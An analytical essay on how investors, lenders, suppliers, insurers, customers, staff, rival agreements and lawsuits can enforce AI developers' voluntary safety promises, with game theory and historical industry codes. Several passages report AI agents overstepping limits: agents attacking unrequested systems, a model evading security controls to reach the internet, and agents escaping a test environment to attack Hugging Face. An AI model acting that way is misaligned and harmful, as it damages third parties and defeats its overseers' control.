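Investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom" as states write their own rules on shareholder proposals, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, already lets some listed companies require a proposer to own $1 million of shares or 3 percent of the company. A large pension fund could easily meet the $1 million threshold, but the small religious and activist investors who often file proposals might not.

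Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027 regardless of what the SEC does, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026). *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026) reports that the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, won the agreement in a settlement and filed a similar proposal at Oracle. The agreement matters more at Microsoft than it would at Meta, where shareholders who make proposals have no chance of winning the vote.

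### What large funds have asked for

In May 2026 the comptrollers of New York City and New York State and the head of CalPERS, California's public employee pension fund, wrote to SpaceX before it sold shares to the public. Press reports had described special voting shares for Musk, an effective veto over his own dismissal, and a rule sending shareholders' claims to private arbitration. The three officials, whose funds hold more than $1 trillion, asked for equal votes or an expiry date on the special shares, a more independent board and the removal of the arbitration rule, according to the NYC Comptroller (2026). They did not ask for any AI safety measure.

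Several Danish pension companies refused to buy SpaceX shares in June. One of them, Velliv, objected to the price and worried that shareholders had very little influence, according to B.T.'s *Flere danske pensionsselskaber holder fingrene fra SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX still raised $75 billion. Shortly before the sale, the index company MSCI had given SpaceX the lowest possible rating for environmental, social and governance risks, the same rating it gave the Russian state after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to *SpaceX får lavest mulige esg-score* (Gelbjerg-Hansen, 2026). The rating was public and severe, like a Sullivan grade of III, but too few investors had rules requiring them to act on it.

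MSCI gave SpaceX its worst grade, but it also added the company to its world index. *Space X giver passive investorer hovedbrud* (Nørgaard, 2026) describes how this forced many funds that track the index to buy the shares.

In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pause the company's IPO until it had fully addressed concerns about AI safety and governance. Levine argued that a catastrophic accident after the listing could badly damage the share price, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). He oversees $330 billion in pension assets, but the city's stake in Anthropic was under $10 million, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*. Selling the whole stake would have made no difference to Anthropic.

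Anthropic contacted Levine within days, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). METR's new access to the company began the same week, but Amodei had committed to embedded evaluators a month earlier, so Levine's letter had little to do with it. البيان's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026) reports that Levine repeated his warning on 2 November, with more emphasis on shareholder rights. The sale went ahead 17 days later with the founders' share intact.

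According to *Danmarks største pensionsselskab siger nej* (Krog, 2026), PFA stayed out of the Anthropic sale and called it too great a risk. Investors can call a purchase too risky for many reasons, including a high price. No large fund appears to have sold an AI developer's shares, or publicly threatened to, because the developer broke a safety commitment. Refusals to invest have so far concerned valuation, governance and general risk. Unlike Connecticut's law, none set a standard that a developer could meet to win the investor back.

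Selective divestment would also require new indexes and published safety grades. New York City's funds held $127 billion in listed shares in March 2026, most of it in products that follow an index, according to the NYC Comptroller (2026). A fund that tracks an index can't drop one company without changing the index or accepting returns that differ from it. But the current index contracts expire at the end of 2026, and the city invited bids for index services that include indexes with environmental or social screens. An index that excluded developers with a failing safety grade is therefore technically possible, though a monitor would first have to publish the grades.

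### Lenders, suppliers and insurers

Banks could have delayed Anthropic's listing by withdrawing from it. In October SOC asked Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, which were managing the sale, to postpone it. Replacing all three would have taken Anthropic weeks or months. None of them withdrew, and they stood to earn fees from the sale.

Lenders could refuse to finance data centres. A refusal would take time to hurt developers, because a large data centre takes a year or more to build and they can keep using the ones they have. So far lenders have concentrated on getting their money back and have yet to use this power to demand safety tests. In 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl helped finance a data centre for Meta in Louisiana in a deal worth about $27 billion. A few months later, the firm reportedly declined to back a $10 billion data centre in Michigan that Oracle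 was developing for OpenAI, because of the financial terms.

Investors' influence over Anthropic may grow. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, counts nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, mostly stretching into the 2030s. The company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and at that pace the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue. Anthropic is growing fast and may never need to borrow heavily. If its growth stalled and it did need to, a lender could ask for almost anything, including an outside safety audit, but would probably ask for faster sales first.

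Cloud and chip companies could harm a developer fastest, because a developer that lost its computing supply would be unable to serve its customers within hours. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing power and own part of the company. Nolan (2026) valued Google's stake at roughly $135 billion in June and reported that Google had committed up to $40 billion more, with $30 billion of that dependent on milestones. A supplier could make an independent safety review one of the milestones in such a deal.

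No major supplier seems to have cut off a leading developer over safety, and each has strong reasons not to. If Google stopped supplying Anthropic, for example, it would damage its own investment and lose a large customer. Google also sells competing models, so Anthropic could plausibly accuse it of using safety as an excuse to hurt a rival.

Insurers could refuse to cover harm caused by AI, and most business policies come up for renewal every year. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI. The largest developers can absorb many losses. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, which is about 1 percent of the cash it held a year later. A hospital or small bank that uses a developer's model is much more exposed, and may stop buying it if its insurer won't cover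 it. Insurers are therefore more likely to affect developers through the developers' customers. They would also need evidence about which models are safer, because excluding all AI claims gives no developer a reason to improve.

### Customers and staff

Business customers can leave quickly, particularly if they pay by use and a rival's model can do the same work. Anthropic would have lost about $1.7 billion in three months if customers who provided a tenth of its third-quarter revenue had left. The maximum penalty for one violation of California's law is $1 million. Sharma advises companies that buy AI to negotiate for notice when promised protections change materially, and for the right to have problems fixed and, where feasible, to leave. Such terms would make part of a safety framework contractually binding.

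Customers have mostly reacted to the product. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to unpopular models, a strong competitor and concerns about how long Anthropic keeps customers' data. If he is right about the data, customers respond to a company's policies when those policies affect them directly. If a developer skipped testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, it would put the public at risk, but the model would be no worse at the customer's work.

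The most forceful customer so far, the US Defense Department, opposed a developer's safety limits. In early 2026 it wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. A federal court ruled on 27 August that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to the timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic kept its commitment even though pressure from a buyer made it burdensome.

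Employees can refuse to work, and a frontier developer's best researchers would be very hard to replace. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within five days. No investor has made a leading developer change course so quickly. But the employees were reversing a decision by a board whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of profit, and many of them owned equity that would have lost value if the company had collapsed.

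Google's staff have pressed for limits on how customers use AI, with mixed results. After thousands of them protested in 2018, Google let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage lapse and adopted the pledge on weapons that it dropped seven years later. In 2024 it fired some workers who had protested against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Some staff at Google DeepMind began organizing a union in 2026 after the company made a new deal with the Pentagon. Joshua Brockwell of Azzad, an investment firm in the Alphabet coalition, worries that Google will find it harder to hire the best people because some students have pledged not to work there.

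Employees may also know about a breach before any outsider does. At Anthropic, they hold a class of shares with votes on certain matters. But those votes can help the founders overrule the trust, and employees' ordinary shares are worth more when a new model comes out on time.

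## Does a code survive when competitors refuse to sign?

Holdouts, meaning competitors that refuse to sign a code or leave it, are a much bigger problem in AI than they were in South Africa. An American company that desegregated its canteen in Johannesburg put itself at almost no competitive disadvantage. A car maker that took down its racial signs still sold the same cars at the same price, so a rival that refused to sign the Sullivan Principles won no customers by refusing. But a frontier AI developer that delays a model may lose its lead, because many customers can switch as soon as a rival releases something better.

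In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

### What a holdout adds to the cost

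The compliance condition has so far put every cost of keeping a promise into *c*. To see the effect of a holdout, let *c* be only what the company pays when all its rivals comply too. Let *h* be the extra profit it loses if a rival does not, and *p* the chance that this happens. The company then keeps its promise if:

*c* + *p* × *h* < *q* × *L* + *b*

For Sullivan signatories, *h* was close to zero, so it hardly mattered to them how many companies stayed out. In the earlier invented example, eight weeks of tests cost a developer $120 million, plus an *h* of another $120 million if a rival was about to release. With the right-hand side at $220 million, the developer would run the tests as long as it thought the chance of a holdout was below 83 percent. If *h* were $400 million, the chance would have to be below 25 percent. A code can therefore collapse before any company has refused to sign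 it, if each company thinks it likely enough that another will refuse.

Amodei thinks that *h* can also be negative, because a careful company attracts recruits. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice, and he calls this a race to the top. It probably works best for practices that are easy to copy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to fit in, which would lead other companies to overestimate its importance. Amodei accepts that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

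### When both companies would rather slow down

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to delay a new model for safety work. The figures below are invented and show each developer's profit in billions of dollars.

| | B delays | B releases early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A delays | A 10, B 10 | A 3, B 13 |
| A releases early | A 13, B 3 | A 6, B 6 |

Both companies earn more if both delay (top left cell) than if both rush (bottom right). They split the market the same way in either case, but when both rush they spend more on computing and accidents. Yet each company earns $3 billion more by rushing, whatever the other does. If B delays, A earns $13 billion by rushing and $10 billion by delaying. If B rushes, A earns $6 billion by rushing and $3 billion by delaying. The same is true for B, so both rush and earn $6 billion each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

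An outside penalty can change the result if the average loss to a company that rushes exceeds $3 billion. If the company has an even chance of being exposed, the loss on exposure would have to exceed $6 billion, which is far more than California's maximum fine.

The companies can also penalize each other if they face the same choice with every new model. Suppose each delays until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. Let *d* be the value today of a dollar of profit from the next model, so *d* is 0.8 if that dollar is worth 80 cents now. Delaying every time is worth 10 / (1 − *d*). Rushing first brings 13 once and 6 in every later round, which is worth 13 + 6*d* / (1 − *d*). Delaying is worth more when *d* is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

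This works only if A finds out what B did. If B can rush for two rounds before A notices, *d* has to be above 0.65, and if A takes three rounds to notice, *d* has to be above 0.75. A monitor that shortens this delay makes restraint possible between companies that care less about the future. It can help even if it can't fine anyone, because the rival does the punishing.

The arrangement breaks down if a company thinks the race is about to end. Many people in AI expect recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves, and some think the first company to achieve it could stay ahead for good. If A believes there is a 70 percent chance that the next model will decide the race, later rounds carry at most 0.3 of the weight they otherwise would, which is below 0.43 even if A doesn't discount future profits at all. A slowdown is therefore hardest to sustain by mutual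 threats when people fear that one company is about to take a permanent lead, which is also when a slowdown seems most urgent.

### What happened to other private codes

The U.S. chemical industry adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1989, when it had a terrible reputation. Five years earlier, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that such codes emerge in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. The chemical industry's trade association made the code a condition of membership but had no working system of penalties for members that ignored it.

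King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies, using figures that plants had to report to the US government. The sample covered 1,500 companies, and the comparison accounted for each plant's size and products. Members cut their pollution significantly more slowly than the rest of the industry, Lenox told The Duke Chronicle (2002). Because companies chose whether to join the association, the comparison can't prove that joining made them worse, but it is strong evidence against the idea that joining made them much better. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

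Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three hazards for such codes. Adverse selection means that the companies with the most to hide are the most eager to join. Moral hazard means that members make less effort once they have joined, and free riding means that a company benefits from the industry's better reputation while leaving the expense to others. Responsible Care survived despite these hazards, partly because polluters could remain members so easily.

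American power companies had more to fear from one another. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, another accident anywhere might have closed every nuclear plant in the country, so the companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. Every company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO's inspectors grade each plant and report the grades privately to the chief executives, and the industry's shared insurer uses them in setting premiums.

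Rees, relying on interviews and documents, credits INPO with much of the improvement in plant safety during the 1980s. But federal rules also became stricter in those years, and every American operator belonged to INPO, which left no comparison group, so his study can't separate INPO's effect from that of the rules. One of his cases suggests that INPO needed the regulator. INPO had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant because operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a severe letter, and the top executives soon left.

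Nuclear operators also had an advantage that AI developers lack. Most of them were local monopolies at the time, so an operator that spent heavily on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less.

Competing clothing brands made an agreement on factory safety in Bangladesh that survived even though a large group of brands refused to sign. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, and more than 200 brands eventually joined. Member brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused inspections or repairs. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and in 2016 they brought two cases. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

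Walmart, Gap and other North American companies refused those terms and started their own scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The best experiment comes from the Alliance, where the economist Laura Boudreau randomly chose which of 84 supplier factories it would press first to comply with a local law on safety committees. The factories pressed first complied more than the others and became slightly safer, with no measurable harm to wages or employment. The Accord had no such comparison group, but according to its own figures, by 2018 factories had fixed more than 80 percent of the hazards found in the first inspections.

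The Accord survived even though some companies refused to sign, because they gained little by refusing. A signatory's annual fee was at most $500,000, and signatories did not lose shoppers to Walmart when their suppliers installed fire doors. The holdouts also faced the same public anger and had to offer an alternative of their own. Arbitration made it risky for signatories to ignore their promises.

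The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had no such protection. The United Nations convened it in April 2021, when investors, campaigners and several governments wanted banks to act on climate change. Members promised that the activities they financed would reach net-zero emissions by 2050, but each bank set its own interim targets and could leave at any time. Republican state officials in the United States then began investigating members, and Texas denied public business to banks it accused of boycotting oil companies. This was the opposite of Maryland's purchasing law, because a bank could now lose a public contract by belonging to a code.

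Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024, and the five other largest American banks followed within about a month. The remaining members loosened the rules in April 2025 and ended the alliance that October. The alliance had probably had little effect even before the departures. The economists Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez compared loans by member and non-member banks in European lending records. Members did not reduce their lending to high-emission industries relative to other banks, and their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets.

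Of the other codes, the banking alliance's is most like the Seoul commitments. Each AI developer writes its own standard, can weaken it without leaving, and may lose business to a less cautious rival. The banks' experience suggests that such a code can collapse quickly once a few large members see an advantage in leaving. But the banks left mainly because of political pressure, so their departure is weaker evidence of what competition alone would do.

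### Amodei's plan to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that if one company paused alone, it would mostly give the lead to those that kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. It supported stopping only if several leading developers in several countries agreed to stop "under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Both arguments are reasonable, but each also gave the company making it a reason to continue for now.

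By September Amodei had changed his emphasis. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks researchers could have learned little from a pause in 2023, when others were already proposing one, because the models were too weak to study for these dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

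Amodei's plan has three steps. Anthropic took the first, embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. The second requires developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third requires governments to negotiate with China. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to checking any promise to slow down. This fits the two-company game, where restraint depends on each company seeing what the other does.

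In November he added five principles for a federal law and some steps that Anthropic would take immediately. The table shows them side by side, based on Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) and Constantin's report.

| Matter | What Anthropic does alone | What waits for a law or for others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the next model | Postpones it from November to January or later | Limits that block training when safety has not kept up |
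| Using a new model in research on better ones | Waits 14 days | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend |
| Release | Holds back general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve | Testing by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release |
| Staff | Moves more than 100 people to safety and security, after dozens earlier | Nothing |
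| China | Nothing | An agreement between governments |

The November delay shows that Mowshowitz went too far in concluding from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The delay is costly, no law required it, and no rival had promised to match it. But Parekh reports that Amodei describes the measures as experiments, so Anthropic can end them without breaking a promise. The 14-day wait is also between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to impose, and Anthropic may use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

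Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to be very expensive. One morning's trading in a volatile new share is weak evidence for anything more, particularly as rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated that weekend.

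### How rivals and critics replied

On the day of Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Musk's statement committed his company to nothing, but Altman promised to bring in embedded evaluators too and said that OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). OpenAI also postponed its own share sale beyond 2026 while it continued this work.

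Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also want limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

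Both leading American developers therefore slowed down for a time in the autumn of 2026, but in different months and for different reasons, and neither made its delay conditional on the other's. In the game, a company that delays unconditionally gives its rival no reason to follow, since the rival earns 13 by rushing. A public offer from Anthropic to wait 60 days if OpenAI did the same, with evaluators at both companies to confirm it, would have tested whether Altman would act on his agreement.

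Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry's politics, objects to the whole approach in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He argues that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself under rules that suit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also expects evaluators who sit beside much better-paid employees to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. He thinks the closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

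Karpf's prediction about revision has some support, since Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause. INPO's experience at Peach Bottom also suggests that private inspectors are more effective when a regulator can close the plant. But the Bangladesh Accord enforced its standards through a contract and arbitration, so Karpf goes too far in saying that monitoring doesn't work without the force of government. He and Amodei are also closer than his title implies, because Amodei wants a law that makes evaluators compulsory. They disagree mainly about whether the companies should help write it.

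Olle Häggström, a mathematician who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, finds the plan far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he calculates that if humanity lost control after six more generations of models, six waits of 14 days would delay that loss by 84 days. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whether or not its rivals do.

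His disagreement with Amodei depends on what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped. If OpenAI took over Anthropic's customers and carried on at the same speed, stopping would gain the public little time and could leave a less careful company in front. If the two companies make each other go faster, as Amodei's worry about accelerating the field implies, then one that stopped would also slow the other. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger, and the autumn's delays were too short to show it.

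### Safety frameworks with a way out

Several developers address the holdout problem in their safety frameworks. An April 2025 clause in OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax safeguards when a rival lacks them, but OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind says more loosely in its framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

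Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause. If a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, because doing so would add little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge that risk openly and to press the American government for regulation. When the company dropped its unilateral pause in February 2026, according to Time, it kept a narrower promise to delay development only if its leaders judged both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. When several developers are within a few months of each other, each can sincerely believe that it is in second place, so under such a promise none of them would have to delay.

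Such clauses can be written in good faith. In the repeated game, restraint is worthwhile because each company threatens to rush if the other does. But the threat works only on a rival that values the first company's restraint. A developer that is far behind, or that expects to win outright, may be glad to see everyone else lower their standards. Carrying out the threat would also harm the public, which had no say in the matter.

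These clauses also allow a company to do less when a rival does less, but don't oblige it to do more when a rival does more. A clause that worked both ways might commit a developer to eight weeks of tests whatever its rivals did, and to twelve if two named competitors also ran twelve. An outside monitor would have to decide when rivals had done less or more, because a developer that is losing customers has a reason to conclude that its rival cheated first.

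### Developers that investors cannot reach

American investors have almost no influence over some of the companies most likely to refuse, such as DeepSeek, which built its early models without outside shareholders. Some other Chinese companies are easier to reach. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies also signed a set of safety commitments from a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024. Those commitments could be a basis for a matching code, but foreign investors have no way to check whether the companies keep them.

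Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, create a further difficulty. A developer that sells access to a model can withdraw it or add a safeguard after a monitor finds a fault. Once people have copied the weights, the developer cannot withdraw those copies or add safeguards to them, and users can often remove the safeguards that came with them. An investor who punished the company at that point would not make the model safer.

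A few large signatories may still be enough for some purposes. Very few companies can afford to train the most capable models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed Amodei's first essay within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, but Nvidia mainly sells chips to AI developers. If the leading American developers all kept to the same delay, none would lose business to another, and *h* would depend on how far behind the best holdout was.

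Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. Suppose it is nine months, and the signatories train two new frontier models a year and wait 90 days before using each one in research. If each wait set them back the full 90 days and Chinese developers kept their pace, the lead would be gone in 18 months. The real loss would be smaller, because the signatories could keep using older models while they waited. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat.

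The signatories' lead matters less when a dangerous capability has already spread. A group of leading developers can delay the arrival of a dangerous new capability, because they would be the first to reach it. But once a holdout has published the weights of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, anyone who wants that help can get it from the holdout's model, even if the signatories refuse to provide it.

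## Can a safety promise be enforced without a law that requires it?

A developer that has signed no code can still be liable for what it tells its customers and investors. When campaigners accused Nike's Asian suppliers of mistreating workers, for example, the company defended its record in press releases and letters. In 1998 a Californian activist, Marc Kasky, sued Nike under the state's Unfair Competition Law, arguing that these statements were false. No law had required Nike to make them, but the California Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that they were commercial speech, which the state can punish if it misleads. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million, which went to a group that monitors factories. In November 2026 California's attorney general and a group of nonprofits each sued AI developers under the same law.

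| Legal route | What the claimant must prove | Who can sue | Main remedy | Use against a frontier developer over safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Securities fraud | A misleading statement that mattered to investors, and usually intent and loss | Investors who traded, and the SEC | Damages and fines | No known judgment |
| Consumer protection | A claim likely to mislead customers | Federal and state officials, and sometimes private parties | Court orders, refunds, penalties | Several states' cases are pending |
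| Public benefit duty | Directors did not honestly or rationally balance the interests involved | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Court orders | No known case |
| Charity law | A charity strayed from its purpose | State attorneys general | Court orders, or conditions on a reorganization | OpenAI accepted conditions in 2025 |
| Contract | The other party broke a term | The parties | Damages, repayment, termination | No known case over a skipped safety test |

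### What a company tells its investors

Under the main federal rule on securities fraud, investors must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, that they relied on the statement when they traded, and that they lost money because of it. The SEC can sue without proving reliance or loss.

A broken promise is often not fraud. If Anthropic intended to keep its promise to pause when it published the promise in 2023, dropping it in 2026 did not make the original statement a lie. Fraud law works much better on statements of fact, such as "we ran these tests on this model before release". A code could require developers to sign such a statement with every release, much as Maryland made bidders certify that they complied with the Sullivan Principles.

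The rules are stricter for a prospectus. People who bought shares in Anthropic's November offering would not have to show that the company knew a statement in the document was false. They could recover up to the difference between the offer price and the value of the shares when they sued. If the shares were then 10 percent below the offer price, buyers in an $81 billion offering could recover at most about $8 billion, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic proved had other causes. That $8 billion is about 8,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

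Investors in other industries have won large sums over companies' statements about safety. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued the company over its stated commitment to safety and the injury rates it had published. A judge refused to dismiss the case, and Massey's new owner settled for $265 million.

Investors who sue over a broken safety promise can recover only what they lost on their shares. If a developer secretly skipped its tests and the share price didn't move when this came out, they would have no damages to claim, however much danger the public had been in. Risk warnings also protect the company. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic's registration statement has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity", so a shareholder would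 struggle to claim that the company hadn't disclosed the danger.

### What a company tells the public

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers and affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove intent. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, partly by claiming to follow a voluntary advertising industry code. The FTC could seek a fine because Google was already under an order from an earlier case. For a first deception, it can usually get only an order covering future conduct.

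State attorneys general have been more active on AI. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, claiming deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, among other things. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the office is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states were suing OpenAI by mid-November over harm to ChatGPT's users.

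California's case against OpenAI comes closest to enforcing a voluntary safety promise. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. It had assured the public that it tested such agents under strict control and constant oversight. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that these assurances were misleading, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack.

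OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims, and only some of them depend on what OpenAI promised. Attorney General Rob Bonta also argues that the testing was a public nuisance, and he could win on that claim even if OpenAI had made no safety promises.

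Bonta can also demand evidence, which METR and other private evaluators can't do. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta complains that the company otherwise sent mostly public material and redacted messages. A subpoena may therefore not be enough unless a judge enforces it.

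Bonta is asking for an order to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of money that people lost, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total fine could be trivial or enormous, depending on what a judge counts as a violation. In a case over pelvic implants, California courts counted each of Johnson & Johnson's misleading communications as a violation, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties. If a judge counted one violation for each misled customer and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

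Private groups must now meet a stricter test than Kasky did when he sued Nike. Californians voted in 2004 to let private parties use the Unfair Competition Law only if they had lost money or property. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that an organization could meet this test by diverting staff time to deal with the alleged misconduct. Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, are seeking an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and will probably need that ruling. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings about AI. For example, it uses as evidence Anthropic's admission that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, a disclosure that helps protect the company from shareholder lawsuits.

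### Duties to a public purpose

Anthropic's stated public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors have a duty to balance this purpose against other interests. To win a lawsuit over that duty, shareholders would have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, failed to inform themselves, or made a decision that no person of sound judgement would approve. People harmed by the company can't sue over this duty unless they also own enough shares. If the shareholders won, a judge would probably tell the directors to decide again.

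Officials had more power over OpenAI, which began as a charity and in 2025 needed their consent to reorganize. While the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the plan that September, they told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required safe deployment and that they would enforce this, according to MLex (2025). The plan went ahead in October after OpenAI accepted conditions, one of which requires the directors of its for-profit company to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. This turned a statement of values into a duty that officials can enforce. But officials could ask for it only because OpenAI needed their consent, and they don't have the same power over Google and Meta, which have never been charities.

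### Contracts

A contract is the most direct way to make a voluntary promise binding. The other party has to prove only that the developer broke a term, not that it meant to. The difficulty is the remedy, because ordinary damages compensate the other party only for its own loss. A bank that buys access to a model loses almost nothing if the developer skips a test of whether the model can help make biological weapons, so its damages would be close to zero.

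The parties to a contract can agree in advance on the consequence of breaking a safety promise. In a sustainability-linked loan, for example, the interest rate rises if the borrower misses an environmental target. On a $10 billion loan, an extra quarter of a percentage point for failing a safety audit would cost a developer $25 million a year. A tougher loan agreement could treat a failed audit as a default, letting the lender demand its money back. In a supply agreement, a cloud company could reserve the right to stop providing computing power. The sums have to be reasonable, because American courts refuse to enforce a payment that is really a punishment.

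An arbitration clause lets the parties take a dispute to a private judge, as unions did under the Bangladesh Accord. It would be particularly useful for a code with Chinese signatories, because China is one of more than 170 countries that have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. An American court judgment is much harder to enforce in China. Arbitration is usually confidential, though, so the code would have to require publication of the results if investors were to act on them.

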